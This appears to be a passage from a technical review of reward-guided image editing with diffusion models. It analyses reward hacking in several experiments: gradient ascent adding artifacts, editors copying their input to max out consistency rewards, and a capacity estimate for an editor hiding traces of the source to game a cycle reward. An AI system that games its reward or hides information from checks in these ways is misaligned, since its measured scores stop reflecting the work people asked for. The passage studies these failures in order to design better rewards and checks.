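Gradient ascent raised ImageReward more than any other method, from 0.154 to 1.909, but HPSv2 fell from 0.2385 to 0.2247 and the aesthetic score from 6.05 to 5.58. Chang and colleagues report that the pictures stayed mostly unchanged apart from severe artifacts, and they call this a clear case of reward hacking.

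Yet gradient ascent also had the best (lowest) LPIPS of any method, and its CLIP-I nearly matched trajectory control's. Going by these averages, an editing program that accepts results when ImageReward rises by at least 1 and LPIPS stays below 0.15 would accept the hacked images from gradient ascent and reject the images from trajectory control. Gradient ascent on pixels leaves every object in place and adds a pattern on top, which raises LPIPS much less than moving or redrawing an object would.

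All three guided samplers also lowered all three held-out scores. FreeDoM's edits scored below gradient ascent's on each of these scores and had by far the highest LPIPS, so they did badly on both realism and source fidelity.

Only trajectory control raised all three held-out scores, but most of the evidence of improvement comes from HPSv2, which rose by 0.014. CLIPScore and the aesthetic score rose by about 1% or less. On Stable Diffusion 3, trajectory control raised ImageReward to 1.853, but HPSv2 rose by only 0.0015 and CLIPScore by 0.0003. The aesthetic score, which doesn't depend on the prompt, rose by 0.12. These figures show no harm, but they give little sign that the images matched people's preferences much better than before.

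The three held-out scores, CLIPScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, don't share a network with ImageReward, which builds on BLIP. But all three build on CLIP, so they may be insensitive to the same flaws. CLIPScore fell by only 0.001 under gradient ascent, too little to reveal the hacking on its own. In Hong and colleagues' test, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score often didn't rate the artifact-free image higher. So although a fall in these scores is a useful warning, a rise is weak evidence that an image is free of artifacts.

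### When the check shares a network with the target

The other three tasks show how much a check depends on the network behind it. These results are also for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one held-out score per task:

| Task | Method | Target | Held-out score | LPIPS | CLIP-I with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-guided | Source | 0.176 | −0.240 (ImageReward) | 0 | 1 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.357 | −0.233 | 0.125 | 0.666 |
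| | Trajectory control | 0.344 | 0.098 | 0.225 | 0.628 |
| Style transfer | Source | 12.19 (lower is better) | 0.476 (CLIP similarity to reference) | – | 1 |
| | Gradient ascent | 4.87 | 0.527 | – | 0.837 |
| | Trajectory control | 5.02 | 0.578 | – | 0.717 |
| Counterfactual | Source | 4.87 | 0.145 (CLIPScore) | 0 | 1 |
| | Gradient ascent | 24.88 | 0.191 | 0.225 | 0.848 |
| | Trajectory control | 23.37 | 0.194 | 0.225 | 0.826 |

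In the text-guided task, gradient ascent had a lower LPIPS (0.125) than in the human-preference task, but its CLIP-I was also lower, at 0.666 compared with 0.920. The portraits appear to have hardly changed when measured by LPIPS, but to have lost much of their content when measured by CLIP-I.

This is probably because the target reward is itself a CLIP score. Each step of gradient ascent follows CLIP's gradient, so it can change the image's CLIP embedding a lot while barely changing the features that LPIPS compares.

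By a rough calculation, the target's rise from 0.176 to 0.357 reduced the angle between the image and text embeddings from about 80 degrees to 69. Turning the image embedding by 11 degrees would have been enough, and would have left CLIP-I at 0.98. The actual CLIP-I of 0.666 corresponds to a turn of about 48 degrees, if both scores use the same version of CLIP. Most of the turn therefore did not raise the target score, and the patterns that raised it also changed the rest of the embedding.

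Trajectory control gives similar evidence. Its LPIPS was 0.225 in both the counterfactual and the text-guided task, but its CLIP-I was 0.826 when the target was a classifier and 0.628 when the target was CLIP. This isn't a controlled test, because portraits differ from ImageNet photographs in other ways.

A check should therefore not share a network with the target. In this task, sharing one probably made the loss of content look worse than it was. With a held-out reward, sharing can instead make the results look better than they are, because a pattern that exploits CLIP may also raise another score that depends on CLIP. Using a different network doesn't make CLIP-I a test of realism, though. Even at 0.666, gradient ascent had the highest CLIP-I of any method in the text-guided task, so a ranking by CLIP-I would still have put the hacked images first.

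Both held-out rewards revealed the reward hacking in this task. Gradient ascent doubled the target score, but ImageReward rose by only 0.007 and HPSv2 fell by 0.004. ImageReward is the more independent of the two, because HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP model.

*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the same failure in its own editor, which trains a small network for each image. When asked to add sunglasses, the editor raised the CLIP score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. The CLIP reward was then replaced with a term that compares the generator's predictions for two descriptions, one of the source and one of the desired result. This produced visible sunglasses, but the CLIP score was only 0.271, lower than that of the failed edit.

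In style transfer, gradient ascent reached the smallest Gram distance but had the lowest CLIP similarity to the reference of any method. That similarity was still higher than the source's (0.527 against 0.476), so the edit achieved some of its aim. An editor that returned the reference picture would score perfectly on the Gram distance and both held-out measures, and only the comparison with the source would reveal the problem. FreeDoM's good style scores may partly reflect this weakness, since its CLIP-I with the source was the lowest of any method, at 0.621.

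Gradient ascent did well on the counterfactual task. Its CLIPScore was 0.191, close to trajectory control's 0.194 and higher than the scores of all three guided samplers, and its LPIPS was the best by a small margin. Chang and colleagues attribute this performance to the classifier's strong resistance to adversarial changes. The CLIPScore supports their explanation because it comes from a network unrelated to the classifier.

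### One point or a whole curve

Each row in these tables describes a method at one guidance scale or reward weight, which the user can change. In the earlier brightness example, reward weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave a final brightness of 0.24, 0.76 and 0.97, and raised the reward from −1 to −0.58, −0.06 and −0.001. Someone who saw only one of these results might call the method faithful but weak at 0.1, or strong but unfaithful at 10.

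A reward–fidelity curve plots a method's results at many strengths, with the target reward on one axis and distance from the source on the other. One method is better than another if its curve shows a higher reward at every distance. The results that no other result beats on both axes form the Pareto front.

Comparing DPS and TFG on the human-preference task shows why the curve is necessary. TFG had a higher ImageReward (1.705 vs. 1.599) but also a slightly higher LPIPS (0.293 vs. 0.288). A stronger setting of DPS might have matched TFG or done worse, and we can't tell which from a single pair of averages.

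Chang and colleagues plotted ImageReward against LPIPS over a range of guidance scales, using 100 images from the human-preference task. They report that trajectory control gave the best trade-off at every editing strength. This comparison is stronger evidence than the table because it doesn't depend on a single guidance scale for each method. A fuller test would also vary the inversion depth, which differed between methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

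A curve of reward against LPIPS can't show whether a method is hacking the reward. Gradient ascent beats trajectory control on both measures in the main table, with a higher ImageReward and a lower LPIPS. The same is true in the counterfactual and text-guided tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A fair comparison therefore needs a third measure, such as a held-out reward or a human rating of quality, taken at the same target reward.

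Zhou and colleagues edited three images for ImageReward at several reward strengths, and recorded ImageReward and the held-out scores as the optimisation continued. At suitable strengths, more rounds raised ImageReward while the held-out scores recovered or stayed high. At the greatest strength, ImageReward ended up little higher than at moderate strengths, but the held-out scores (HPSv2, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score) all kept falling. An editor could stop when a held-out score such as HPSv2 falls, but that score would then have helped to choose the result, so checking the final images would require a different held-out score.

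*ConicFlow* (2026) instead compares edits by different methods at a matched reward and plots reward against control effort. In its harder examples, such as turning a green field red or opening a sleeping cat's eyes, none of the methods made the requested change. Matching the reward makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't ensure that the edits succeeded.

### What people saw

Chang and colleagues recruited 42 people online, showed each of them 50 edited images beside their sources, and asked three questions. Did the image change noticeably towards the goal? Did it stay faithful to the source? Did it look realistic, without obvious artifacts? The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

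| Method | Change towards the goal | Faithfulness to the source | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.53 |
| DPS | 3.28 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| FreeDoM | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| TFG | 3.02 | 2.94 | 2.74 |
| Trajectory control | 3.67 | 3.60 | 3.36 |

Gradient ascent had the best target score in all four tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but people rated it lowest for change towards the goal. This is the experiments' most direct evidence of reward hacking, because it compares the reward with what people could see. People rated trajectory control highest on all three questions, though its quality rating of 3.36 was only moderately above the middle of the scale.

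The ratings also conflict with some of the automatic checks. TFG beat DPS on the target reward in three of the four tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and on HPSv2 and CLIPScore in the human-preference task, but people preferred DPS on all three questions. The study gives one average per method for each question, so it doesn't show which tasks caused the difference. Still, the conflict is a reason to be careful about small differences between methods on a held-out reward.

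### Computing cost and the choice of settings

Trajectory control took 60.6 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 23.7 for gradient ascent and 14.8 to 37.3 for the guided samplers. On Stable Diffusion 3, running at half precision, it took 42.0 seconds, compared with 13.3 to 30.5 for the guided samplers. The extra time of about 40–60% that Chang and colleagues report fits only the comparison with TFG. DPS was about four times as fast as trajectory control on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three times as fast on Stable Diffusion 3. Chang and colleagues also report that trajectory control kept its advantage when the other methods had the same computing budget.

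Several features of the experiments limit what we can conclude. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, and Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, and a newer generator might filter the reward's gradient differently. The source images in two of the four tasks were generated, and generated images may be easier to invert than photographs. The researchers themselves chose the settings for the competing methods and adapted those methods to Stable Diffusion 3. The curve reduces the concern that the settings favored the researchers' own method, but only for one reward and 100 images.

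### A rerun by a competing team

Zhou and colleagues reran trajectory control in October 2026 as a baseline for their own editor. They used the same four tasks, 300 images for each and the published settings. The table compares trajectory control with the best of DPS, FreeDoM and TFG on each measure, all on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Task and measure | Original: trajectory control | Original: best guided sampler | Rerun: trajectory control | Rerun: best guided sampler |
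|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference, ImageReward (target) | 1.891 | 1.705 | 1.898 | 1.691 |
| Human preference, HPSv2 | 0.253 | 0.236 | 0.267 | 0.261 |
| Style, Gram distance (target, lower is better) | 5.02 | 5.46 | 9.00 | 5.48 |
| Style, DINO similarity | 0.247 | 0.225 | 0.159 | 0.265 |
| Counterfactual, logit (target) | 23.4 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| Counterfactual, CLIPScore | 0.194 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.184 |
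| Text-guided, CLIP (target) | 0.344 | 0.326 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| Text-guided, ImageReward | 0.098 | −0.110 | −0.621 | −0.509 |

In the human-preference task, trajectory control beat all three guided samplers on ImageReward and on every held-out score, with both generators. The other results were weaker. In the counterfactual and text-guided tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, trajectory control still had the highest target reward of the four methods, but a guided sampler did better on the held-out score in the table. In the counterfactual task on Stable Diffusion 3, trajectory control had the lowest target logit of the four.

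Trajectory control lost its style-transfer advantage in the rerun. It reduced the Gram distance to 9.00, compared with 5.02 in the original, and all three guided samplers did better on that measure and on both held-out scores. The two teams edited different pictures, and differences in how they prepared the images might also matter. Trajectory control may have made weaker edits that kept more of the source, but the rerun's tables don't include LPIPS or CLIP-I with the source, so they can't show whether it did. The tables also compare each method at a single setting, with the same risk of a misleading ranking.

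Because Zhou and colleagues' editor competes with trajectory control, their comparisons of the two warrant caution. They have less reason to favour DPS or FreeDoM, so their ranking of the older methods is probably less affected.

The rerun also included another form of gradient ascent, which changes the generator's compressed version of the image, so the reward's gradient passes through the decoder. On Stable Diffusion 3, this method scored 1.865 on ImageReward and 0.2608 on HPSv2, close to trajectory control's 1.833 and 0.2619. Its CLIPScore was slightly higher and its aesthetic score was lower (5.63 compared with 5.79). Pixel ascent had scored well below trajectory control on HPSv2 in the original experiments, so the decoder may provide part of the protection that trajectory control seems to offer. However, Zhou and colleagues don't report scores for the unedited images, so their results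 can't show whether either method raised or lowered the held-out scores.

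## Rewards for preserving the source, and how they are exploited in turn

Trajectory control protects a photograph indirectly, by penalizing departures from the path that leads to it. The direct approach is to score how well an edit preserves what it should not change, and to train or steer the editor on that score too. But an editor can maximize any such score by returning the photograph unchanged.

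### An editor that returned its input

Zhao and colleagues, whose image generator drew black silhouettes, ran into this problem when they trained an editor. Their framework, FIRM, gives each edit two scores from 1 to 5, an execution score for how well it carries out the instruction and a consistency score for how well it preserves everything else. They rescale both scores to between 0 and 1 for training.

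Both scores come from FIRM-Edit-8B, a multimodal language model that the team fine-tuned on 370,000 examples. To make the examples, they had a larger model describe the differences between the two images before rating the edit, because such models are better at describing differences than judging them. Existing datasets had few bad edits, so the team also rewrote some instructions so that they no longer matched the edits. FIRM-Edit-8B's scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.53 points for execution and 0.73 for consistency, compared with 0.66 and 1.12 for the model before fine-tuning.

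The first reward was the plain average of the two scores. With it, the editor learned to return images nearly identical to its input. Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 helped only slightly. Zhao and colleagues then switched to a product, which they call Consistency-Modulated Execution:

$$R=\text{Execution}\times(0.6+0.4\times\text{Consistency}).$$

They compared the three rewards by training Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 on each and testing the resulting models on two benchmarks. GEdit-Bench gives separate marks out of 10 for meaning (whether the edit did what the instruction asked) and perceptual quality. ImgEdit gives one mark out of 5.

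| Reward | GEdit meaning | GEdit quality | GEdit overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 Execution + 0.5 Consistency | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 Execution + 0.4 Consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 Consistency) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

Of the four editors, the one that copied its input had the highest perceptual quality. Detecting this kind of hacking requires measuring whether the editor made the requested edit, since measures of source fidelity and realism do not reveal it.

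### What the sum and the product each reward

A few invented edits show how the three formulas differ:

| Edit | Execution | Consistency | Equal sum | 0.6/0.4 sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source returned unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Partial edit, some damage | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Poor edit, less damage | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Half-finished edit, source intact | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
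| Perfect execution, source destroyed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under the equal sum, the copy beats the partial edit by 0.5 to 0.475. With weights $w_E$ and $w_C$ on execution $E$ and consistency $C$, copying beats editing whenever

$$E<\frac{w_C}{w_E}\,(1-C).$$

Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the ratio from 1 to 2/3. The partial edit now scores higher than the copy, but the poor edit still scores slightly lower, at 0.39 against 0.4. With any positive weight on consistency, some edits will score lower than an unedited copy.

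Yet a perfect edit scores 1 under each of these sums, which is higher than a copy scores. Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to consistency being much easier to raise than execution. The training method probably makes this worse. It compares 16 candidate edits for each instruction, and when the instruction is too hard for the editor, the candidate that changes the image least tends to score highest. The same weights handle every instruction, so what the editor learns from hard instructions could lead it to change little on easy ones too.

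The product removes this incentive, because consistency adds nothing to the reward when execution is zero. This depends on the scorer detecting copies. If it mistakenly gives a copy an execution score of 0.25, the copy's reward is also 0.25, higher than the poor edit's 0.21. When Zhao and colleagues replaced FIRM-Edit-8B with two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, training lowered the GEdit meaning score from 8.15 to 8.04 and 7.94, respectively. They report that these models often miss small changes and so give scores that are too high.

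The product also makes damage to the source cheaper. An edit with perfect execution that destroys the source scores 0.6, exactly as much as one with execution 0.6 that leaves the source intact. More generally, the gain in execution that makes up for a small loss of consistency is

$$\frac{0.4\,E}{0.6+0.4\,C}$$

per unit lost. This is 0.4 for an edit that is already perfect and never more than 2/3, whereas under the equal sum it is always 1. Take the portrait whose sitter should smile. A broadly smiling stranger (execution 1, consistency 0) earns 0.6 under the product, while the right sitter with half a smile earns 0.5. The equal sum ranks them correctly, at 0.5 and 0.75.

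The benchmark scores show no sign that the trained editor exploited this, but training lasted only 150 steps. A stricter formula such as $\sqrt{E\times C}$ would give zero to both the copy and the stranger, and 0.71 to the sitter with half a smile, but it would make the reward depend more heavily on the consistency score, which is the less accurate of the two. Zhao and colleagues didn't include such a formula in their comparison.

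### Copying a product

Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) found the same exploit with a different reward. In *ProductConsistency*, they trained editing models to place a product in an advertising scene without altering its shape, logo or printed text. The source images were generated product shots on a plain white background.

One of their rewards compared only the product, which an object detector and a segmentation network cut out of the input and edited images. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two cut-outs. The editor learned to reproduce the input image, even though it should have been free to change the background, which didn't count toward the score.

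Putting a bottle on a sunlit shelf changes its lighting, size and perhaps its angle, and each change slightly lowers its similarity to the source image. A model can avoid this reduction by leaving the whole image unchanged, and it loses no reward for failing to produce the new scene.

Khanna and colleagues' alternative compares descriptions. Each source image came from a written product description, $c_{\text{src}}$. A language model looks at the edited image and writes a new caption, $c_{\text{edit}}$, for the product in the centre. The reward is the similarity of the two texts' embeddings:

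$$R_{\text{cycle}}=\cos\big(\phi(c_{\text{src}}),\,\phi(c_{\text{edit}})\big).$$

A second reward, with equal weight, penalises spelling errors in the text on the product. The team also tried EditReward, an existing model of human preferences between edits. These are the results for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, with GPT-5.1 as the judge for the last three columns:

| Reward | Character errors (lower is better) | CLIP similarity of product | DINO similarity of product | Product consistency | Aesthetics and instruction following | Text fidelity |
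|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.068 | 0.873 | 0.708 | 8.46 | 8.25 | 7.60 |
| EditReward | 0.277 | 0.919 | 0.781 | 8.76 | 8.31 | 8.95 |
| Similarity of cut-outs | 0.207 | 0.954 | 0.880 | 9.09 | 5.39 | 9.21 |
| Similarity of captions | 0.208 | 0.925 | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.89 |

The editor that copied the source image came first on five of the six measures. The reward used SigLIP 2 embeddings, while the checks used CLIP and DINO. Checking with a different network often exposes adversarial patterns, but it didn't expose the copying because an identical image gets a perfect score from all three. Only the judge's rating for aesthetics and instruction following revealed the failure. Khanna and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which favours the most thoroughly hacked checkpoint when the reward is flawed.

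The caption reward doesn't score execution either, and a copied image would still earn close to the maximum. It probably works better because a caption such as "a green bottle with a white wordmark" stays the same when the lighting changes. A good edit therefore scores almost as high as a copy, so there is little to gain by copying. But the reward misses damage to anything the caption doesn't mention. Its advantage over EditReward was also small, with average judge scores of 8.71 and 8.68.

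As the paper defines it, the spelling reward also has a gap. It adds up errors only over the words that a text-recognition model finds on the edited product and matches to the original words. A missing word adds no error, so blurring a difficult label could improve the score, unless the code counts missing words or the caption reward offsets the gain.

### Rewarding an edit that can be undone

The caption method goes from text to image and back to text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniRL-Zero*, instead go from image to image and back. Their editor follows an instruction such as "Add a forest background", and then edits the result again with the reverse instruction, "Remove the forest background". If the first edit preserved everything else, the second should recover the source. The total reward is

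$$R=\lambda_1R_{\text{edit}}+\lambda_2\,\text{CLIP}(x^{\text{src}},x^{\text{cycle}})+\lambda_3R_{\text{quality}},$$

where $x^{\text{cycle}}$ is the image after both edits and $R_{\text{edit}}$ measures whether the first edit moved the image's CLIP embedding in the direction that the instruction calls for.

This is a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness as FIRM's first reward. An editor that copies its input both times recovers the source perfectly and loses only the edit term. The usual direction score is the cosine of the angle between the change in the image embedding and the change in the text embedding, which doesn't depend on the size of either change. Adding a faint pattern that moves the image embedding in the right direction could therefore earn as high an edit score as a visible edit.

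The cycle reward can also favour edits that leave hidden traces of the source. Suppose the instruction is to remove a red cap, and the reverse instruction is to put a cap back. A correct first edit leaves no sign of the cap's colour or logo, so the second edit has to guess them. An editor that left a faint trace of the cap could restore it more accurately and earn a higher reward. The reward also can't detect damage that the second edit repairs, such as a colour cast over the whole picture, because it doesn't compare the source with the first edited image.

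How much could such a trace carry? According to the paper's supplement, the base model's training adds noise to the compressed source image, using $0.8z+0.2\epsilon$ in place of $z$. This makes a hidden message harder to read. Assume that the reverse edit gets the same noise, that the values of $z$ have a standard deviation of 1, and that the trace has a standard deviation of 0.05. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then allows at most

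$$\frac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{(0.8\times0.05)^2}{0.2^2}\right)\approx0.028\text{ bits}$$

per value. If the compressed image has 32,768 values, that comes to about 930 bits, or 116 bytes. This is far too little to store a photograph but enough for a sentence describing the cap, and the cycle reward needs only a high CLIP similarity, which depends mostly on such broad content. The noise therefore blocks a detailed hidden copy but not a useful hint.

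This is an upper limit for ideal coding and doesn't show that the trained editor hid anything. With only 200 training examples and a method that learns from scores alone, the editor may never have found such a code. Wang and colleagues didn't test for one. A simple test would be to compress or slightly blur the first edited image, or to give the reverse edit to a different, frozen editor. If recovery became much worse, and by more than it did before reward training, hidden traces would be a likely cause.

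Wang and colleagues report that training improved both similarity to the source and agreement with the instruction at all four strengths of text guidance tested. Testing several strengths gives better evidence than testing one, and the results suggest that the editor didn't simply copy the source. But the training rewards and the evaluation both used CLIP, so the comparison does little to rule out faint patterns that influence CLIP.

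### Six rewards and a tether

The methods so far use rewards to train an editor's weights. *RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and instead balances six rewards while sampling each image. It mixes the photograph with random noise, then denoises it, guiding each step with the rewards' combined gradient.

Three of the rewards compare the whole image with text, using SigLIP, the Perception Encoder network and the preference reward HPSv2 respectively. A fourth measures whether the regions matching the instruction contain what was requested. An object reward uses a segmentation network and penalises signs of the requested object outside its mask. The last is based on a question about the finished edit, such as "What is on the person's head?", and is higher when a vision-and-language model gives the right answer a higher probability.

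A controller sets the reward weights at every step. It starts from a template for adding, removing or restyling, and raises the weight of any reward that has just fallen. This makes it harder for the sampler to raise one reward by lowering another, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that all six rewards share.

None of the six rewards compares the edit with the photograph. Susladkar and colleagues describe the Perception Encoder reward as a measure of perceptual fidelity, but the supplement to *RewardFlow* defines it as the similarity between the image and the instruction. Only a separate term refers to the source:

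$$-\lambda J^\top(\hat x_1-x^{\text{src}}),$$

where $\hat x_1$ is the posterior mean, $x^{\text{src}}$ is the compressed photograph, $J$ contains the derivatives of $\hat x_1$ with respect to the noisy state, and $\lambda$ is 1.5. This is the kind of restoring force that DPS, FreeDoM and TFG lack. Susladkar and colleagues call it a KL tether. Unlike the usual KL penalty, it measures the divergence from a Gaussian centred on the photograph, not from the pretrained generator. It pulls on the whole image, including the part that the user wants to change.

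The method was tested on PIE-Bench, which has 700 images with masks marking the area to edit. The benchmark measures preservation outside the mask with metrics such as PSNR, which compares pixel values, and SSIM, which compares local structure. It also uses CLIP to measure how well the whole image and the edited area match the target description.

| Method | Structure distance ×10³ (lower is better) | PSNR | LPIPS ×10³ (lower is better) | SSIM ×10² | CLIP, whole image | CLIP, edited area |
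|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | 8.39 | 29.63 | 35.27 | 87.44 | 28.21 | 24.51 |
| RewardFlow on Flux | 7.78 | 31.21 | 40.55 | 89.67 | 29.44 | 26.62 |
| RewardFlow on Qwen Image | 7.64 | 32.09 | 38.47 | 90.21 | 29.78 | 27.57 |
| Qwen Image, without the tether | 9.56 | 29.98 | 40.26 | 87.23 | 27.98 | 26.13 |
| Qwen Image, SigLIP reward only | 11.23 | 26.33 | 45.22 | 84.09 | 19.33 | 21.22 |

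The Flux row is the fairer comparison because most of the earlier editors also used Flux. RewardFlow beat the best of them on every measure except LPIPS.

Removing the tether worsened preservation and also lowered both CLIP scores, so at this strength, holding the image near the source didn't weaken the edit. The choice of rewards affected preservation even more. Going from the SigLIP reward alone to all six raised PSNR by 5.76, while adding the tether raised it by 2.11. Rewards that target the right object leave the rest of the picture alone, so they protect the source even though they don't measure preservation. However, Susladkar and colleagues added the rewards in a fixed order, so the gain from each one may depend on which came before it.

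The last row looks like reward hacking because steering by image–text similarity alone gave the lowest image–text similarity of any method in the experiment, as measured by CLIP. The paper doesn't report the SigLIP score for that run, so weak edits could also explain the result.

The supplement also plots all six rewards rising during sampling and presents this as a sign that the method isn't overfitting to any single reward. The plot can't show this, because these are the rewards the method optimizes. The CLIP scores are a better check, but several of the target rewards come from similar image–text networks. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports human ratings.

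### Why a preservation score needs the instruction

The tether can't distinguish a requested change from an accidental one. LPIPS and CLIP-I have the same limitation because their only inputs are the source and edited images. Suppose the source shows a man in a cap and the edit shows him bareheaded. If the instruction was "remove the cap", the edit preserved everything it should have. If the instruction was "add sunglasses", the edit should have kept the cap. The pair of images is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it alone is also the same and must be wrong for at least one of the instructions.

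PIE-Bench marks the area to edit with a mask, but the mask only roughly matches what the instruction should change. Turning on a lamp should also change the light on the opposite wall, and removing a person should also remove their shadow. Someone has to decide which of these changes an edit requires.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, train a vision-and-language model to make that decision. It reads the instruction, looks at both images, writes a short rationale and gives a preservation score from 0 to 25. Training compares the score with a reference $y$ through

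$$\sum_{s=0}^{25}p(s)\left(\frac{s-y}{25}\right)^2,$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the model gives to score $s$. This penalises indecision as well as bias. If $y$ is 15 and the model splits its probability equally between 5 and 25, its average is exactly right, but the loss is 0.16.

A correct number doesn't teach the model which parts of the images to examine, so Li and colleagues add two teachers, both slowly updated copies of the model that receive extra evidence during training. The local teacher receives only matching close-ups from the two images, which help it detect a changed logo or face. The joint teacher receives the close-ups and the full images, so it can also judge whether a change follows from the instruction. Each teacher is given the model's rationale and predicts probabilities for every next word, which the model learns to match.

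The teachers can be wrong about the score, so the method first corrects them. It replaces each teacher's distribution with the closest one, in KL divergence, whose expected squared error is at most 0.01, equivalent to a typical error of 2.5 points out of 25. This multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by $e^{-\lambda d(s)}$, where $d(s)$ is the squared error of score $s$. The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form, with the error as a negative reward. For each training batch, the method uses only the teacher whose gradient is better aligned with that of the scoring loss, or neither if both conflict with it.

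Li and colleagues tested how often each model ranked two edits of the same photograph in the same order as people did for preservation:

| Scorer | EditReward-Bench | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the untrained smaller model | 39.8% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 53.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.7% | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
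| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 80.7% |

The larger PreserveReward model had the best average on all three benchmarks. Training the smaller model on reference scores alone raised its EditReward-Bench result from 39.8% to 67.3%, which was most of its improvement. The teachers' corrections and selection added the remaining 13.3 points.

The gap between FIRM-Edit-8B and PreserveReward may be partly due to their different rating scales. A scorer that gave two edits the same rating was counted as wrong if people preferred one of them. A model with five possible ratings produces more ties than one with 26, so it can lose points even when its ratings are reasonable.

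Reinforcement learning with PreserveReward-27B as the reward model raised the preservation score of the editor Qwen-Image-2.1 from 8.86 to 8.99 out of 10 on GEdit-Bench and from 3.67 to 4.07 out of 5 on KRIS-Bench, which tests edits that require knowledge or reasoning. Training with FIRM-Edit-8B instead lowered the scores to 8.75 and 3.41. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the images, so the test didn't rely on the reward model's own scores.

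But these scores measure only preservation, and an unchanged photograph preserves everything. Li and colleagues show some successful edits but report no execution scores for the trained editors, so some of the gain may come from editors that change less than the user asked. Judging preservation more accurately doesn't remove the incentive to copy the source. Researchers could test whether PreserveReward improves editing by replacing the consistency score in FIRM's product with PreserveReward's score and measuring execution and preservation separately.

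## Making the reward harder to exploit

A fidelity constraint limits how far an image can move towards images that a flawed reward scores highly. Researchers can also repair the reward, or change the gradient they take from it, so that exploits gain less reward. Smoothing the reward is effective against fine adversarial patterns. Flaws that the reward doesn't penalize, or scores higher, require new examples or a different reward.

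### Averaging the gradient over altered copies

Averaging a reward over noise makes its slope gentler, so one obvious repair for guidance is to score many noisy copies of the posterior mean. Shen and colleagues rejected this in 2024 because an image has so many values that a good average would need an impractical number of copies. Their alternative, random augmentation, changes the image in a few broad ways instead. Each sampling step has four parts:

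1. The generator computes the posterior mean $\hat x_1$.
2. The method makes several copies of it and applies a random transformation to each, such as shifting it, resizing it, adjusting its colours or blanking out a patch.
3. The reward network scores every copy, and the method averages the gradients over the set of transformations $\mathcal T$:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\nabla_{x_t}\,r\big(T(\hat x_1(x_t))\big).$$

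4. The sampler takes its ordinary step and adds a multiple of $g_t$.

Averaging the reward gradient over small shifts of the image can work where averaging over noise does not, because it favours broad changes over speckle. If the reward is linear, averaging over noise leaves its gradient unchanged. But if that gradient is a random speckle pattern, shifting it by a few pixels gives a pattern unrelated to the original, so the average of 10 shifted versions is about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times shorter. A gradient that raises overall brightness is the same after any shift, so averaging does not shorten it.

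Shen and colleagues justify the method with a more general smoothing proposition. If a loss lies between $-C$ and $C$, averaging it over random perturbations with density $p$ makes it Lipschitz with constant $C\int\|\nabla p\|$. The proposition supports the method only loosely. It assumes the same distribution of perturbations for every image, but the effect of a shift depends on the image. For Gaussian noise on a 512×512 image, the formula also gives about $887\,C/\tau$, roughly a thousand times weaker than their earlier bound of $0.8\,C/\tau$.

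The generated images give more direct evidence. The ResNet-50's gradients had produced no recognisable bird, but with 10 transformations the bird's colour and shape began to emerge. Shen and colleagues then added random augmentation to FreeDoM and generated faces from segmentation maps, sketches and text. FID fell from 38.65 to 33.31 for maps, from 52.18 to 41.26 for sketches and from 46.13 to 41.25 for text. These runs also used a new step-size rule, which takes longer steps where the gradient is small, so the scores don't show how much augmentation contributed.

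Random augmentation doesn't remove a reward's bias towards bright images. Even if the method randomly brightens or darkens each copy of an image, a brighter original still gives brighter copies, so the averaged gradient points towards brightness.

### Lowering the score before taking the gradient

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* turns its measure of steepness into a training method, RSA-FT. The method replaces the reward of an image with the lowest reward nearby:

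$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho}r(x+\delta).$$

An image on a narrow spike of the reward loses most of its score under this definition, while an image on a broad plateau loses little. Each training step approximates this minimum as follows:

1. The generator, with weights $\theta$, makes an image $x$ from random noise and a prompt, and the reward network scores it.
2. Backpropagation gives the reward's gradient with respect to both the image and the weights.
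3. The method computes the small change to the image that lowers the score fastest, $\delta=-\rho\,\nabla_x r/\|\nabla_x r\|$.
4. It does the same for the weights, $\varepsilon=-\rho_w\nabla_\theta r/\|\nabla_\theta r\|$.
5. The generator makes the image again from the same noise with weights $\theta+\varepsilon$. The method adds $\delta$ to this image, scores it, and uses the gradient of the new score to update the original weights $\theta$.

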